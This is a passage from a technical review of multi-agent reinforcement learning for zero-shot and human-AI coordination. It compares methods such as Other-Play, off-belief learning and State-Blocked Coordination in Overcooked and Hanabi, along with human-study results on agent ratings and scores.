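All these agents learned one kitchen at a time, whereas Jha and colleagues varied the kitchen and kept to self-play. The two approaches maximise different averages. If S(π₁, π₂, m) is the score of two policies in kitchen m, a method based on a pool of partners P looks for the policy π with the highest average of

S(πᵢ, π, m), over partners πᵢ in P, with m fixed

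whereas Jha and colleagues used

S(π, π, m), over many kitchens m

A small grid game shows why this might help. Two players start on opposite sides and earn points while they stand on different green squares. Self-play agents can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails if a partner has learned the opposite. An agent trained with several partners can learn to take whichever square the other leaves free, but the agents that Jha and colleagues trained with Fictitious Co-Play failed when the squares moved. Agents that had practised with random starting positions and random squares could adapt both to their partner and to moved squares. With new partners, on a layout they had not trained on, they reached a normalised score of 0.931, compared with 0.955 for an ideal player.

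The program that generated the Overcooked kitchens took the walls from one of the five standard layouts, placed the equipment where the cooks could reach it, and sometimes rotated the result. The five standard kitchens themselves never appeared in training. Fictitious Co-Play agents trained on just one kitchen earned no points in 100 newly generated kitchens.

Eighty people tested the agents, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The agents trained across kitchens beat the Fictitious Co-Play agents (p < .001), although only the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in the test kitchen. E3T scored highest. It is a self-play method that makes the training partner act randomly some of the time and teaches the agent to predict its partner's actions.

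In cross-play, Jha and colleagues' agents had done better than E3T, the reverse of the result with people. The comparison is imperfect because the cross-play scores were averaged over five kitchens, while people played in only two. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to choose an agent for people by how well it plays with other agents.

### Why new kitchens are not enough

An agent that practises with a copy of itself in many kitchens can still learn a rule, such as "go clockwise around the loop", that works in every kitchen as long as the partner follows it too, which a copy always does. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found that agents trained in many kitchens differed in which direction they took. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring, some tended to go up, which starts a clockwise trip, and others tended to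 go right.

The paper also tested the idea in a simpler task, where two players earn a reward only if they both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained with many goal positions did well when the goals moved, but they scored lower with partners from other training runs. Jha and colleagues had not seen this failure in the green-square game. Varied surroundings seem to remove some conventions and leave others, depending on the task.

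The method that the paper proposes, Cross Environment Co-Play, varies partners and kitchens together. The researchers first trained agents by self-play in many generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late checkpoints, as in Fictitious Co-Play. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again in many kitchens. The training maximises

E[S(π_c, π_p; m)] − λL

where π_c is the new agent, π_p is a partner from the pool, m is a kitchen, and E is the average over both partners and kitchens. L is the agent's error in predicting the next state of the game, and λ sets how much that error counts.

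Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens, but hadn't got good results with standard networks. The prediction task was meant to help. At each step, the agent predicts the next state of the kitchen from the game so far and its own next move, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner. When the researchers removed the task, cross-play scores dropped.

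The finished agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot holds two onions, the pot on the right holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer right-hand pot, apparently relying on the partner to bring the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to go for the top pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. When the agent played with people, the researchers could also read a rough estimate of each person's skill from its network. The people with the highest estimates reported the most experience with Overcooked on average.

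Seventy-three people then played one game with each of six kinds of agent, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, which included Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and agents trained across kitchens without varied partners. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. But the comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored the cross-kitchen agents in the earlier study.

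The researchers measured how much the partners in each pool differed in their actions in the five standard kitchens. The pool their agent had practised with scored 0.30, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.31, while CoMeDi's was the most varied at 0.43. This supports Sarkar and colleagues' point about the two walking routes, that a larger difference in actions does not necessarily give an agent more useful practice.

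### Blocking parts of the game

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* instead keeps the agent in one kitchen, without a separately trained pool of partners, and creates variety by changing the reward. Its method, State-Blocked Coordination, picks a situation from earlier games and penalises a partner for getting into it or close to it. The partner still has to make soup, so it must find another way. For example, if the penalised situation lies on its usual path, it may learn to go around the other side.

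The method trains two policies together. The first is given the situation that carries the penalty and learns to play while avoiding it. The second, which people will eventually play with, trains partly with a copy of itself and partly with these restricted partners, without being given the situations they avoid. Some situations, such as picking up a plate, are essential for making soup, so a partner that avoids them is useless. The method therefore estimates how much each penalty would reduce the score and gradually picks the most damaging ones less often.

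The study compared several of the methods in the same kitchens. These are average scores with an agent's own copy and with agents from other runs of the same method:

| Training method | Counter Circuit: own copy | Counter Circuit: other agents | Coordination Ring: own copy | Coordination Ring: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 158 | 32 | 287 | 41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 103 | 107 | 159 | 166 |
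| GAMMA | 66 | 74 | 143 | 142 |
| E3T | 121 | 38 | 181 | 98 |
| Many kitchens, own copy as partner | 82 | 52 | 203 | 175 |
| State-Blocked Coordination | 246 | 168 | 333 | 316 |

An agent can have a small gap between the two scores and still play badly. In Counter Circuit, GAMMA's agents scored as well with each other as with themselves, but neither kind of pair served many soups. State-Blocked Coordination had a larger gap there but did far better with other agents. Without the restricted partners, its score with other agents in that kitchen fell from 168 to 38.

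Forty people then each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven kinds of agent in each of the five kitchens. State-Blocked Coordination had the highest scores in all five. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for how well the pair coordinated. So an agent can become a good partner in a familiar kitchen without practising in any other. The experiments did not test whether it could cook in a new kitchen, which is the main attraction of training across kitchens.

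The rankings in this literature change from one study to the next, so they need some caution. Jha and colleagues found that agents trained across kitchens beat Fictitious Co-Play in cross-play on average, but in the table above, Fictitious Co-Play scores twice as much as those agents in Counter Circuit. The studies used different training lengths and different versions of the rival methods. The State-Blocked Coordination study tuned its own method's penalty settings separately for each kitchen and did not compare that method with Cross Environment Co-Play or CoMeDi. Nearly every new method has come first in the study that introduced it, so the human studies are better evidence that varied practice helps than that any one method is the best.

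### Soups served and work shared

All these studies use the number of soups as their main measure, but a pair can serve many soups without cooperating much. In most of the kitchens, one competent cook can do every job alone. The agent from Strouse and colleagues averaged 10.6 deliveries with the human proxy and 8.6 with an untrained network, which helps only by accident, so about four fifths of the score was available with almost no help. The score alone doesn't show whether the agent ignored the proxy or worked with it. A third of the agent's training partners had also been untrained networks, so its training rewarded being able to cook alone.

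In the 2021 study, people clearly preferred the clone-trained agent to the agent from the group of 32 (p = .003), although the two did not differ significantly in how many dishes they delivered with people. Several comments were about how the work got done. One participant, who moved more slowly than the agents, preferred those that would accept tomatoes and plates over those that just worked independently.

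Score and ratings conflict most clearly in the study by Jha and colleagues, where people preferred the agents trained across kitchens to E3T, even though E3T scored higher. Participants rated a version with some extra practice in the test kitchen significantly above E3T (p < .01). The agents trained across kitchens also collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents lost points because they adapted. If a person followed a poor plan, the agent went along with it or moved out of the way, while E3T may have acted mainly to raise the score.

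Which of those two is the better partner depends on what the person wants. Someone paid by the dish might choose E3T. But training an agent only to maximise soups penalises it for every soup lost by giving way, even when the person would have been glad to be let past. Collision counts and ratings also help in judging a partner, though an agent that cooks alone in its own corner will also avoid collisions.

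In the Forced Coordination kitchen, at least, a high score requires work from both cooks. State-Blocked Coordination ranked first with people there too. Strouse and colleagues found that Fictitious Co-Play delivered at least as many dishes in that kitchen as the other agents, but that people sometimes preferred another partner. The studies with 80 and 73 participants did not test people there.

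## Hanabi: training agents not to invent codes of their own

In the card game Hanabi, players can see everyone's cards except their own, whereas both cooks in the original Overcooked can see the whole kitchen. Hanabi players therefore depend on their partners for information, and the rules limit how much partners can share. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI research, and much of the work on zero-shot coordination has used it since.

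The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team tries to build a stack in every colour, from the 1 up to the 5, and scores a point for each card on a stack, so the maximum is 25. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards and does one of these things on their turn:

- **Give a hint.** The player names a colour or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches, for example "your first and third cards are red". A hint costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
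- **Discard a card.** This gets one token back.
- **Play a card.** If it is the next card in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, the card is lost, and so is one of the team's three lives.

After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when the deck has run out and everyone has had one more turn. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, although many researchers have instead counted the cards already on the stacks.

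### Why a hint means more than it states

Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. Identifying a card completely usually takes two hints, one for colour and one for rank, and there are 25 cards to play. Although one hint can cover several cards, there are too few hints to identify all 25 this way, so good players read more into a hint than its literal content.

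Suppose Ann tells Ben that one of his cards is red. It is the red 1, and nobody has played a red card yet. Ben doesn't know the rank, but he can ask why Ann spent a token on that card now. The most likely answer is that he can play it. According to Bard and colleagues, even beginners reason like this in their first game.

Experienced players also use a move called the finesse. Suppose the white stack has only its 1, the red stack is empty, and Ann tells Cal that he has a 2. It is the red 2, but Cal will probably take it for the white 2 and play it, which would lose the team a life. Ben plays before Cal and can foresee the mistake. Ann could foresee it too, so her hint makes sense only if Ben is holding the red 1, probably as the card he drew last, and will play it first. If he does, the team can play two cards using one token.

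### Codes from self-play

Ben can work out what Ann means because her hint would be pointless otherwise. Self-play can also produce codes that nobody could work out. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the leftmost card. Any colour could stand for any card, provided both players have learned the same code.

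Hu and colleagues found codes of this kind in agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the best learning method for Hanabi. One agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card". An agent from a separate training run took the same hint to mean "play your second card", and the team can lose a life as a result.

They trained twelve such agents, using four network designs and three runs of each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when playing with copies of themselves, but only 2.52 when paired with one another.

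### The lever worth 0.9

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy, Other-Play, with the lever game mentioned earlier. Two strangers score 1 if they pull the same one of ten identical levers, and they average 0.1 because they can only guess.

Now suppose one of the levers is worth 0.9 instead of 1. If the strangers choose at random among the other nine, they average 1/9, about 0.11. But only one lever is worth 0.9, so both can pick it out without having agreed on anything and score 0.9 every time.

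Ordinary self-play would never settle on the 0.9 lever, because two agents that train together can learn to pull the same lever for a reward of 1. Training with a varied pool of self-play partners, as in Fictitious Co-Play, wouldn't lead to it either. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that the best response to such a pool is to choose at random among the nine levers with a reward of 1, since those are the ones the partners pull. The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the partner has also prepared to play with a stranger.

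Other-Play applies this reasoning to any game with known symmetries. A symmetry is a way of relabelling the game's situations, actions and observations that leaves its rules and rewards exactly as they were. Swapping two of the levers that pay 1 is a symmetry. Swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not, because the rewards change. Where self-play maximises J(π¹, π²), Other-Play maximises

E[J(π¹, φ(π²))]

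where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π²) is the partner's policy after that relabelling. If the policy is "pull lever 3" and lever 3 pays 1, the relabelled partner pulls any of the nine equal levers with the same probability, and the pair averages 1/9. If the policy is "pull the 0.9 lever", relabelling changes nothing and the pair gets 0.9.

The argument for maximising the Other-Play score is that it equals the average score two designers' agents would get together if the designers used the same method but shared no labels. Hu and colleagues model such designers by giving each player an independent random relabelling. Other-Play relabels only the partner, but relabelling both players in the same way can't change their score, so we may apply one more random relabelling to both. The first player's policy has then been relabelled once and the partner's twice. Two random relabellings in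 a row amount to a single random one, so the players now have independent relabellings. If one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than to use it too, and no other shared method would give the pair a higher score.

### Shuffling the colours

In Hanabi, the symmetries are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Ranks can't be rearranged, because a 1 must be played before a 2. To train with Other-Play, Hu and colleagues gave each agent its own random renaming of the colours in every game. One agent's blue might be its partner's green, so when the first agent hints blue, the partner receives a hint about green. The hint still identifies the right cards, because those cards are green under the partner's naming. But "blue means discard your first card" no longer works as a code, because the colour the partner receives changes from game to game.

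They tried this with and without an extra training task, in which the agent predicted whether its cards were playable, safe to discard or unknown. The figures are average scores for twelve agents per method.

| Training method | Own copy | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, prediction task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

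Other-Play barely lowered the agents' scores with their own copies and greatly improved their play with others. The prediction task did too, and on its own it improved cross-play slightly more than Other-Play did on its own. Hu and colleagues think the task encourages agents to act on what hints literally reveal. Both changes therefore contributed to the rise in the cross-play score from 2.52 to 22.07, with Other-Play adding about 4.4 points when the prediction task was already in place.

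Shuffling the colours also doesn't prevent some codes. One agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code works however the colours are renamed, but a partner from another training run can't guess it. Agents seemed to need a capable network to develop codes like this. Those with the simplest networks cooperated with one another almost perfectly, and more pairings went wrong as the networks became more complicated.

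### Twenty people from a board game club

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players knew Hanabi but weren't experts, and nobody told them anything about the agents. Some deals are much harder than others, so whenever one person played a deal with the Other-Play agent, someone else played the same deal with the self-play agent.

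People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three (p = .004). It tended to give a colour hint either to tell its partner to keep a card or as the first of two hints, followed by a rank hint. Hu and colleagues note that experienced players don't usually play this way, but that it is easy to understand.

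These averages count the cards on the stacks even when a team had lost all its lives, which scores zero under the published rules. That happened in 9 of the 20 games with the Other-Play agent and 17 of the 20 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent still did better, but it was far from a reliable partner. An earlier study had reported about 15 points for people playing with a hand-written agent, so learning had not yet clearly improved on programming by hand.

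For this test, Hu and colleagues used the best self-play agent they could find from earlier work, rather than one of the twelve that averaged 2.52 together. It scored 20.99 with others trained in the same way from different random starting values, which makes the comparison fairer. The two agents tested therefore had fairly similar cross-play scores, yet their scores with people differed by more than six points. With only 20 games per agent, the size of that difference is very uncertain, but a good cross-play score evidently did not make the self-play agent a good partner for people.

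### When Other-Play has two answers

The proof behind Other-Play assumes there is only one best policy. Treutlein and colleagues showed that there can be several, and that these can be incompatible with each other.

Their example has two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players score 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. They can only guess in the first round, but afterwards each sees what the other did. If they matched, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching levers. If they didn't, they have to guess again.

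"Repeat" and "switch" are equally good by Other-Play's measure. If both players use the same policy, they average 0 in the first round. Half the time they match in that round and then score 1 for certain in the second. The other half they average 0 again, so their total averages 0.5. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after matching in the first round, and their total averages −0.5. In the experiments, some runs of Other-Play learned to repeat and others learned to switch. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain why the basic version of Other-Play scored over eight points less in Hanabi with other agents than with its own copy.

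Treutlein and colleagues remedy this by adding a tie-breaking rule. Every designer trains several policies with Other-Play, uses a shared formula to give each one a number, and keeps the policy with the highest number. The formula must not depend on labels, or the designers would get different answers. Treutlein and colleagues computed the numbers using a neural network with fixed random weights. They proved that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal for the strict problem, and it came close to the best possible score in tests with up to 32 policies per designer.

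Treutlein and colleagues then argued against their own solution. Designers who share a random network for breaking ties have agreed in advance on something arbitrary, which zero-shot coordination was supposed to rule out. A rule such as "prefer the simpler policy" would be easier to defend, and it would favour repeating over switching. But in another of their games, one player has an extra job in the last round, so the players are no longer interchangeable. If they fail to match in the first round, Other-Play trains one of them to change levers, and the choice of player looks arbitrary. Treutlein and colleagues think it would be more sensible for both to choose at random again. No tie-breaking rule can produce that policy, because Other-Play never learns it.

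They concluded that the strict problem was badly stated. In their version, designers may share the general idea of a learning method but no code, settings or random seeds. They admit that nobody has drawn a sharp line between a general idea and an implementation detail.

### Off-belief learning: treating past moves as random

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries and removes only the codes that depend on them. In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) looked for a method that would prevent all arbitrary codes.

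Self-play allows agents to develop their own codes because the meaning of a hint is circular. The meaning of "blue" depends on when the partner says it, which depends on how the agent will respond. Any consistent pair of habits works, and each training run settles on its own. Off-belief learning removes this circularity by fixing in advance how the agent interprets past actions.

The method starts by assuming that past moves came from a policy, π₀, that picks every move at random. If a random player hints that a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green, because a random player chooses moves without considering the cards they can see. The agent then forms a belief about its own hand, which is a probability for each combination of cards it might be holding. This belief is based on the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, but not on why anyone made a move.

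The agent still has to decide what to do next, and for this it assumes that everyone will play well from now on. The value of an action a is

Q(a) = E[score from taking a and then following π₁]

where the average E is over the hands that the belief allows, and π₁ is the policy being learned, which both players will follow for the rest of the game. The agent prefers the actions with higher values, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where T is a small number that controls how often it takes a slightly worse action.

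π₀ and T together determine a single π₁. On the last turn of the game, π₀ already fixes the belief, which fixes the value of each action and therefore the probability of choosing it. That settles how the last player will act, which fixes the values on the turn before, and so on back to the start. If two designers begin with the same π₀ and T, their agents will therefore do as well together as with their own copies.

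Hanabi is too big for anyone to calculate this exactly, so Hu and colleagues approximated it:

1. They let random players play many games and trained a network to predict a player's hand from what that player had observed.
2. Whenever the learning agent chose an action, they drew an imaginary hand from that network's predictions and worked out what the action would do if the agent really held it.
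3. They had the partner respond to the imaginary situation using the current version of π₁, and adjusted the agent's estimate of the action's value accordingly.

Hu and colleagues explain that giving ordinary self-play agents these literal beliefs as extra information would not have stopped the agents from developing private conventions.

They also tested the method in another version of the game, where Bob tries to guess whether Alice sees a cat or a dog. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can also decline to guess, for half a point. Self-play agents learned to use the light as a code, but half of them used it for the cat and half for the dog. Pairs from different runs scored 10 or −10, depending on whether their codes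 agreed. The off-belief agents ignored the light because a random Alice would be equally likely to switch it on for either animal. Instead, Alice removed the barrier, and every pair scored 5.

An agent that expects its partner to act randomly in the future as well would not find this solution. If Bob might do anything after seeing the animal, giving up points to show it to him is useless, so the agent ends the game for 1 point. Off-belief learning avoids this because it assumes that only past actions are random.

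### Building meaning back in, one level at a time

A player who ignores why a partner gave a hint misses a lot of information. After training π₁, Hu and colleagues trained a new agent to interpret past moves as if π₁ had made them, and they repeated this several times. They call the successive agents level 1, level 2 and so on.

A level-1 agent takes Ann's hint that a card is red to mean only that the card is red. When it gives hints, it chooses ones whose literal content will be useful to its partner. A level-2 agent assumes that its partner plays this way, so it can infer that a hinted card is probably worth knowing about. If the partner passes up a move that looked good, the level-2 agent can infer that the partner has seen a reason against it. Agents at each further level interpret moves by assuming that their partner plays at the level below. In Fukushima and Puphal (2026), *What and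 Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, cards played by level-1 agents succeed only slightly more often than their literal information predicts, and the margin grows with each level.

The scores below are for two-player games. Hu and colleagues paired agents with others trained by the same method, with an Other-Play agent that mainly used rank hints to tell its partner to play a card, and with a similar agent that they had steered towards colour hints.

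| Training method | Own copy | Other runs | Agent that signals by rank | Agent that signals by colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 |
| Other-Play with prediction task | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
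| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

Nearly 21 points is a surprisingly good score without any conventions, and it suggests that conventions add about three or four points in this game, at least for partners this capable. Level-1 agents knew both the colour and rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. When they played a card knowing only its rank, it was usually safe to play whatever its colour.

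The last two columns show that agents trained by the same method can play well with each other but badly with a partner that uses a different convention. Other-Play agents do well together partly because nearly all of them settle on signalling by rank, a convention that shuffling the colours does not prevent. With a partner that signals by colour, the same agents averaged 4.05. Off-belief agents coped with both partners, though the higher levels did better with the colour-signalling partner and slightly worse with the rank-signalling one. The next section covers how the agents did with a network that imitated human players.

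### What off-belief learning gives up

A level-1 agent scores lower because it is cautious. Higher-level agents recover those points by assuming a partner who has reasoned level by level, which a stranger may not have done. The guarantee of a single answer also becomes less reliable in practice. In the cat-and-dog game, Hu and colleagues found that separate runs began to differ at higher levels because small errors about rare situations at one level grew at the next.

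The method also relies on players taking turns. In a one-round game where both players act at once, neither has a past move to interpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play. Designers can get around this by pretending that one player moves first and hiding that move from the other. The second player then assumes that the first followed π₀, which settles the second player's choice. But reversing the pretended order can change the resulting policy, so the designers would have to agree on the order. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) reports that off-belief learning fails completely in the lever game, where Other-Play succeeds easily, and that it is difficult to apply to OvercookedV2. The paper's own method improves on Other-Play by learning useful symmetries from play, so nobody has to list them beforehand.

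Finally, an off-belief agent doesn't learn its partner's habits during a game. People often do, and may establish a new convention after a few turns. Hu and colleagues noted that their method could not reproduce this.

### Ordinary self-play with one setting changed

In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) got better cross-play in Hanabi from ordinary self-play with PPO than from the specialised methods that had seemed necessary for several years. They changed one number, raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05, and after training had the agents always take their most likely action. The entropy coefficient sets the size of a small bonus that many learning algorithms give an agent for keeping its choices varied, so that it doesn't commit to one action too early.

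| Two-player Hanabi | Own copy | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, coefficient 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Self-play, coefficient 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.30 |

The improvement was even larger with more players. In four-player games, the average with other runs rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

The reason is clearer in a small game with three options. Two are risky, and each scores 2 points if both players choose it but loses 2 if they choose different risky options. The third is safe and scores 1 whenever either player chooses it. With a small bonus, each pair commits early to one of the risky options, and different pairs commit to different ones. A large bonus keeps each player from favouring either risky option enough for its partner to rely on it. The risky options then average about 0, so the safe one looks best in every run. For an idealised version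 of the training, Forkel and colleagues proved that a large enough bonus always leads to the same policy, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries without anyone having to specify them.

A large bonus can also stop agents from learning the best cooperative plan. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where showing the animal loses 8 points, the best plan that needs no code scores 2. But while the bonus keeps Bob's guesses unreliable, informing him isn't worth losing 8 points, so Alice learns to end the game for 1 point. Something similar happened in Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Agents from different runs agreed with one another only when the bonus was so large that they could hardly play.

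Part of self-play's poor record with strangers in earlier comparisons therefore came from a setting that researchers had usually tuned without looking at cross-play. In Overcooked, cross-play sometimes kept improving up to a coefficient of 0.5, though Forkel and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had used one above 0.1. Off-belief learning remains the method for specifying what each move should mean, but it is slow. One level-6 agent took more than 240 hours to train on a single graphics card, compared with more than 40 for a self-play agent.

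### Do separately written programs still agree?

If one setting can make a difference of nine points, two designers using the same method might still produce incompatible agents because they programmed it differently. Most studies can't detect this, because they run a single program several times with different random starting values.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, 2026) used Yokai to test Other-Play for this problem. They made 22 versions of the training program, which differed in details such as the type of network, how its starting weights were chosen and whether the learning rate fell during training. They trained eight agents with each version and dropped the 11 versions whose agents played poorly even with their own copies. Agents from the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within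 the margin of error.

Dropping the weak versions seems reasonable, since a designer can see a poor self-play score without an outside partner. A more serious limit is that one team wrote all 22 versions by altering one basic program. Two teams working only from a published description might differ in ways that this team did not think to vary. Wolski and colleagues agree that the ideal test would have several teams write the program from scratch, but they consider this too expensive. They did not test off-belief learning, or any method in Hanabi.

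## Hanabi: how agents fare with human conventions

Other-Play and off-belief learning discourage agents from inventing private codes, but neither teaches them the codes that people already use. Experienced Hanabi players expect a partner to follow particular rules about which card a hint concerns and what to do with it. An agent that takes hints literally will miss much of what such a player means, and the player may read meanings into the agent's hints that aren't there.

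### The H-Group's conventions

The H-Group, a community of players that began in 2016, has published one of the most detailed systems of conventions. Its members agree on the conventions before a game and play on a website called Hanab Live. According to the H-Group's *About* page, they wrote everything down once the list had become long. They ask newcomers to spend about an hour on *The Beginner's Guide*, and they compare playing without it to people looking for each other in a dark room with their arms flailing. These are some of the basic rules:

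- **Chop.** The oldest card that no hint has touched is the one to discard next.
- **Play clues and save clues.** A hint either promises that a card can be played or warns the partner not to discard it.
- **Single focus.** Each hint is about one card, even if it touches several.
- **Good touch.** Players give hints only about cards that the team will eventually play.

Other groups interpret hints differently. Chen (2023), in *the depth of hanabi*, recalls first playing with people who took a hint to mean "play all" of the cards it touched. Under the H-Group's rules, the same hint would be about only one of those cards, so two players, one from each group, could lose lives even if both followed their own rules correctly. Board Game Arena, a website for playing board games, warns that teams fail when their members interpret hints very differently, and it lets whoever sets up a game display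 which convention the table will use.

A hint can mean that a player should play a card it doesn't touch. Suppose all five stacks have reached 1, and Ann tells Ben that one of his older cards is a 3. No 3 can be played yet, but Ben takes the hint as a promise that his 3 will be playable once the missing 2 is on the table. The H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* says he should first look for that 2 among the cards that earlier hints have touched and, if none matches, play his untouched cards from left to right until he plays the 2. Ben finds no match, so he plays his leftmost untouched card, knowing only that it isn't a 3. It turns out to be the red 2, so his 3 must be red.

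This is the finesse again, with both cards in one player's hand. Ben could perhaps have worked out that Ann had a 2 in mind, but he could not have learned from the rules of Hanabi to start from the left. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* describes a related move called the bluff. In its example, a hint to Cathy makes Bob think he is holding the red 2. He plays his newest untouched card, which is actually the blue 1 but is also playable. Cathy, who had thought her hinted card was the red 2, now knows that it is a higher red card.

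### Twenty-nine people and two partners

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because its training was meant to prepare it for unfamiliar partners.

Each of the 29 participants played a practice game, then three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell people which agent they were playing with. Participants rated the agent after every game and compared the two agents at the end.

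Scores with SmartBot and with the Other-Play agent did not differ significantly (p = .709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable, thought it the better player, and felt that they and SmartBot understood each other better. Of the eight direct comparisons, only the one about mental effort showed no significant preference. Some people's comments suggested that playing with the Other-Play agent took little effort because they had stopped trying to work with it. After the agent failed to act on several hints, one person complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

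Participants who scored well with the Other-Play agent did not necessarily prefer it. One collected 70 points in three games with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot, yet expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. So did the two others who had reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent.

The 19 people who considered themselves experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner whose moves they can't predict. They also point out that Other-Play assumes its partners prepare to play with strangers, whereas people usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards.

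The preference result is more convincing than the score result. Scores in Hanabi depend partly on the deal, and the study didn't give both agents the same deals. With only 29 people, it could easily have missed a real difference in score. It also tested only one agent of each kind, so it could not show whether people dislike learned agents in general.

### Which agents people rated highly

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment from the same laboratory, with 241 people and eight agents, including one that chose moves at random. Each person played four games with each of two agents, and the first game with each agent was for practice. The researchers combined answers about trust, predictability, mutual understanding and teamwork into a single rating.

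Off-belief learning agents were among the highest rated, so people don't always prefer a hand-written partner to a learned one. The Other-Play agent and SmartBot received similar ratings this time. The change from the 2021 study may come from the choice of participants, because that study recruited mostly experienced players, and its few novices also rated the two agents about the same.

A team's score was again a poor predictor of what people thought of their partner. With the random agent excluded, the correlation between score and rating was 0.20, so score accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with agents trained by other methods did not significantly predict ratings (r = 0.05). The best predictor was a measure of how strongly one player's move influenced the other's next move, but its correlation with ratings was only 0.33.

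Participants could also click a button whenever their partner's last move seemed questionable. Of the clicks after an agent played a card, 43 per cent were for cards the agent already had enough information to know were unplayable. Of the clicks after a discard, 13 per cent were for cards the agent could have known were playable. Agents rarely made such moves when playing with one another, but people evidently noticed them. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look like obvious mistakes, or explaining the moves to people in advance. An apparent mistake might be part of a good longer plan, but a human partner may lose trust before the plan succeeds.

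### A test with imitated players

Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat exactly, so in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies for Hanabi that other researchers can use to test their agents. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from Hanab Live, all played with H-Group conventions. Players combine these conventions in different ways depending on their skill, so strategies vary across the games.

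They first used behaviour cloning on these games. The clones had learned the conventions but were fragile. When a two-player clone played with a copy of itself, the pair lost all three lives, and so scored zero, in 11 or 18 per cent of games, depending on the clone. With three players, this happened in 66 to 76 per cent of games.

The researchers then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. Training minimised

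(1 − λ)·L + λ·D

where L is the usual self-play loss, which favours higher scores, and D measures how far the proxy's move probabilities differ from the original clone's. λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the improved agents played badly or in ways that didn't fit with people. With it, the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points with their own copies, and they scored zero in at most one game in a thousand.

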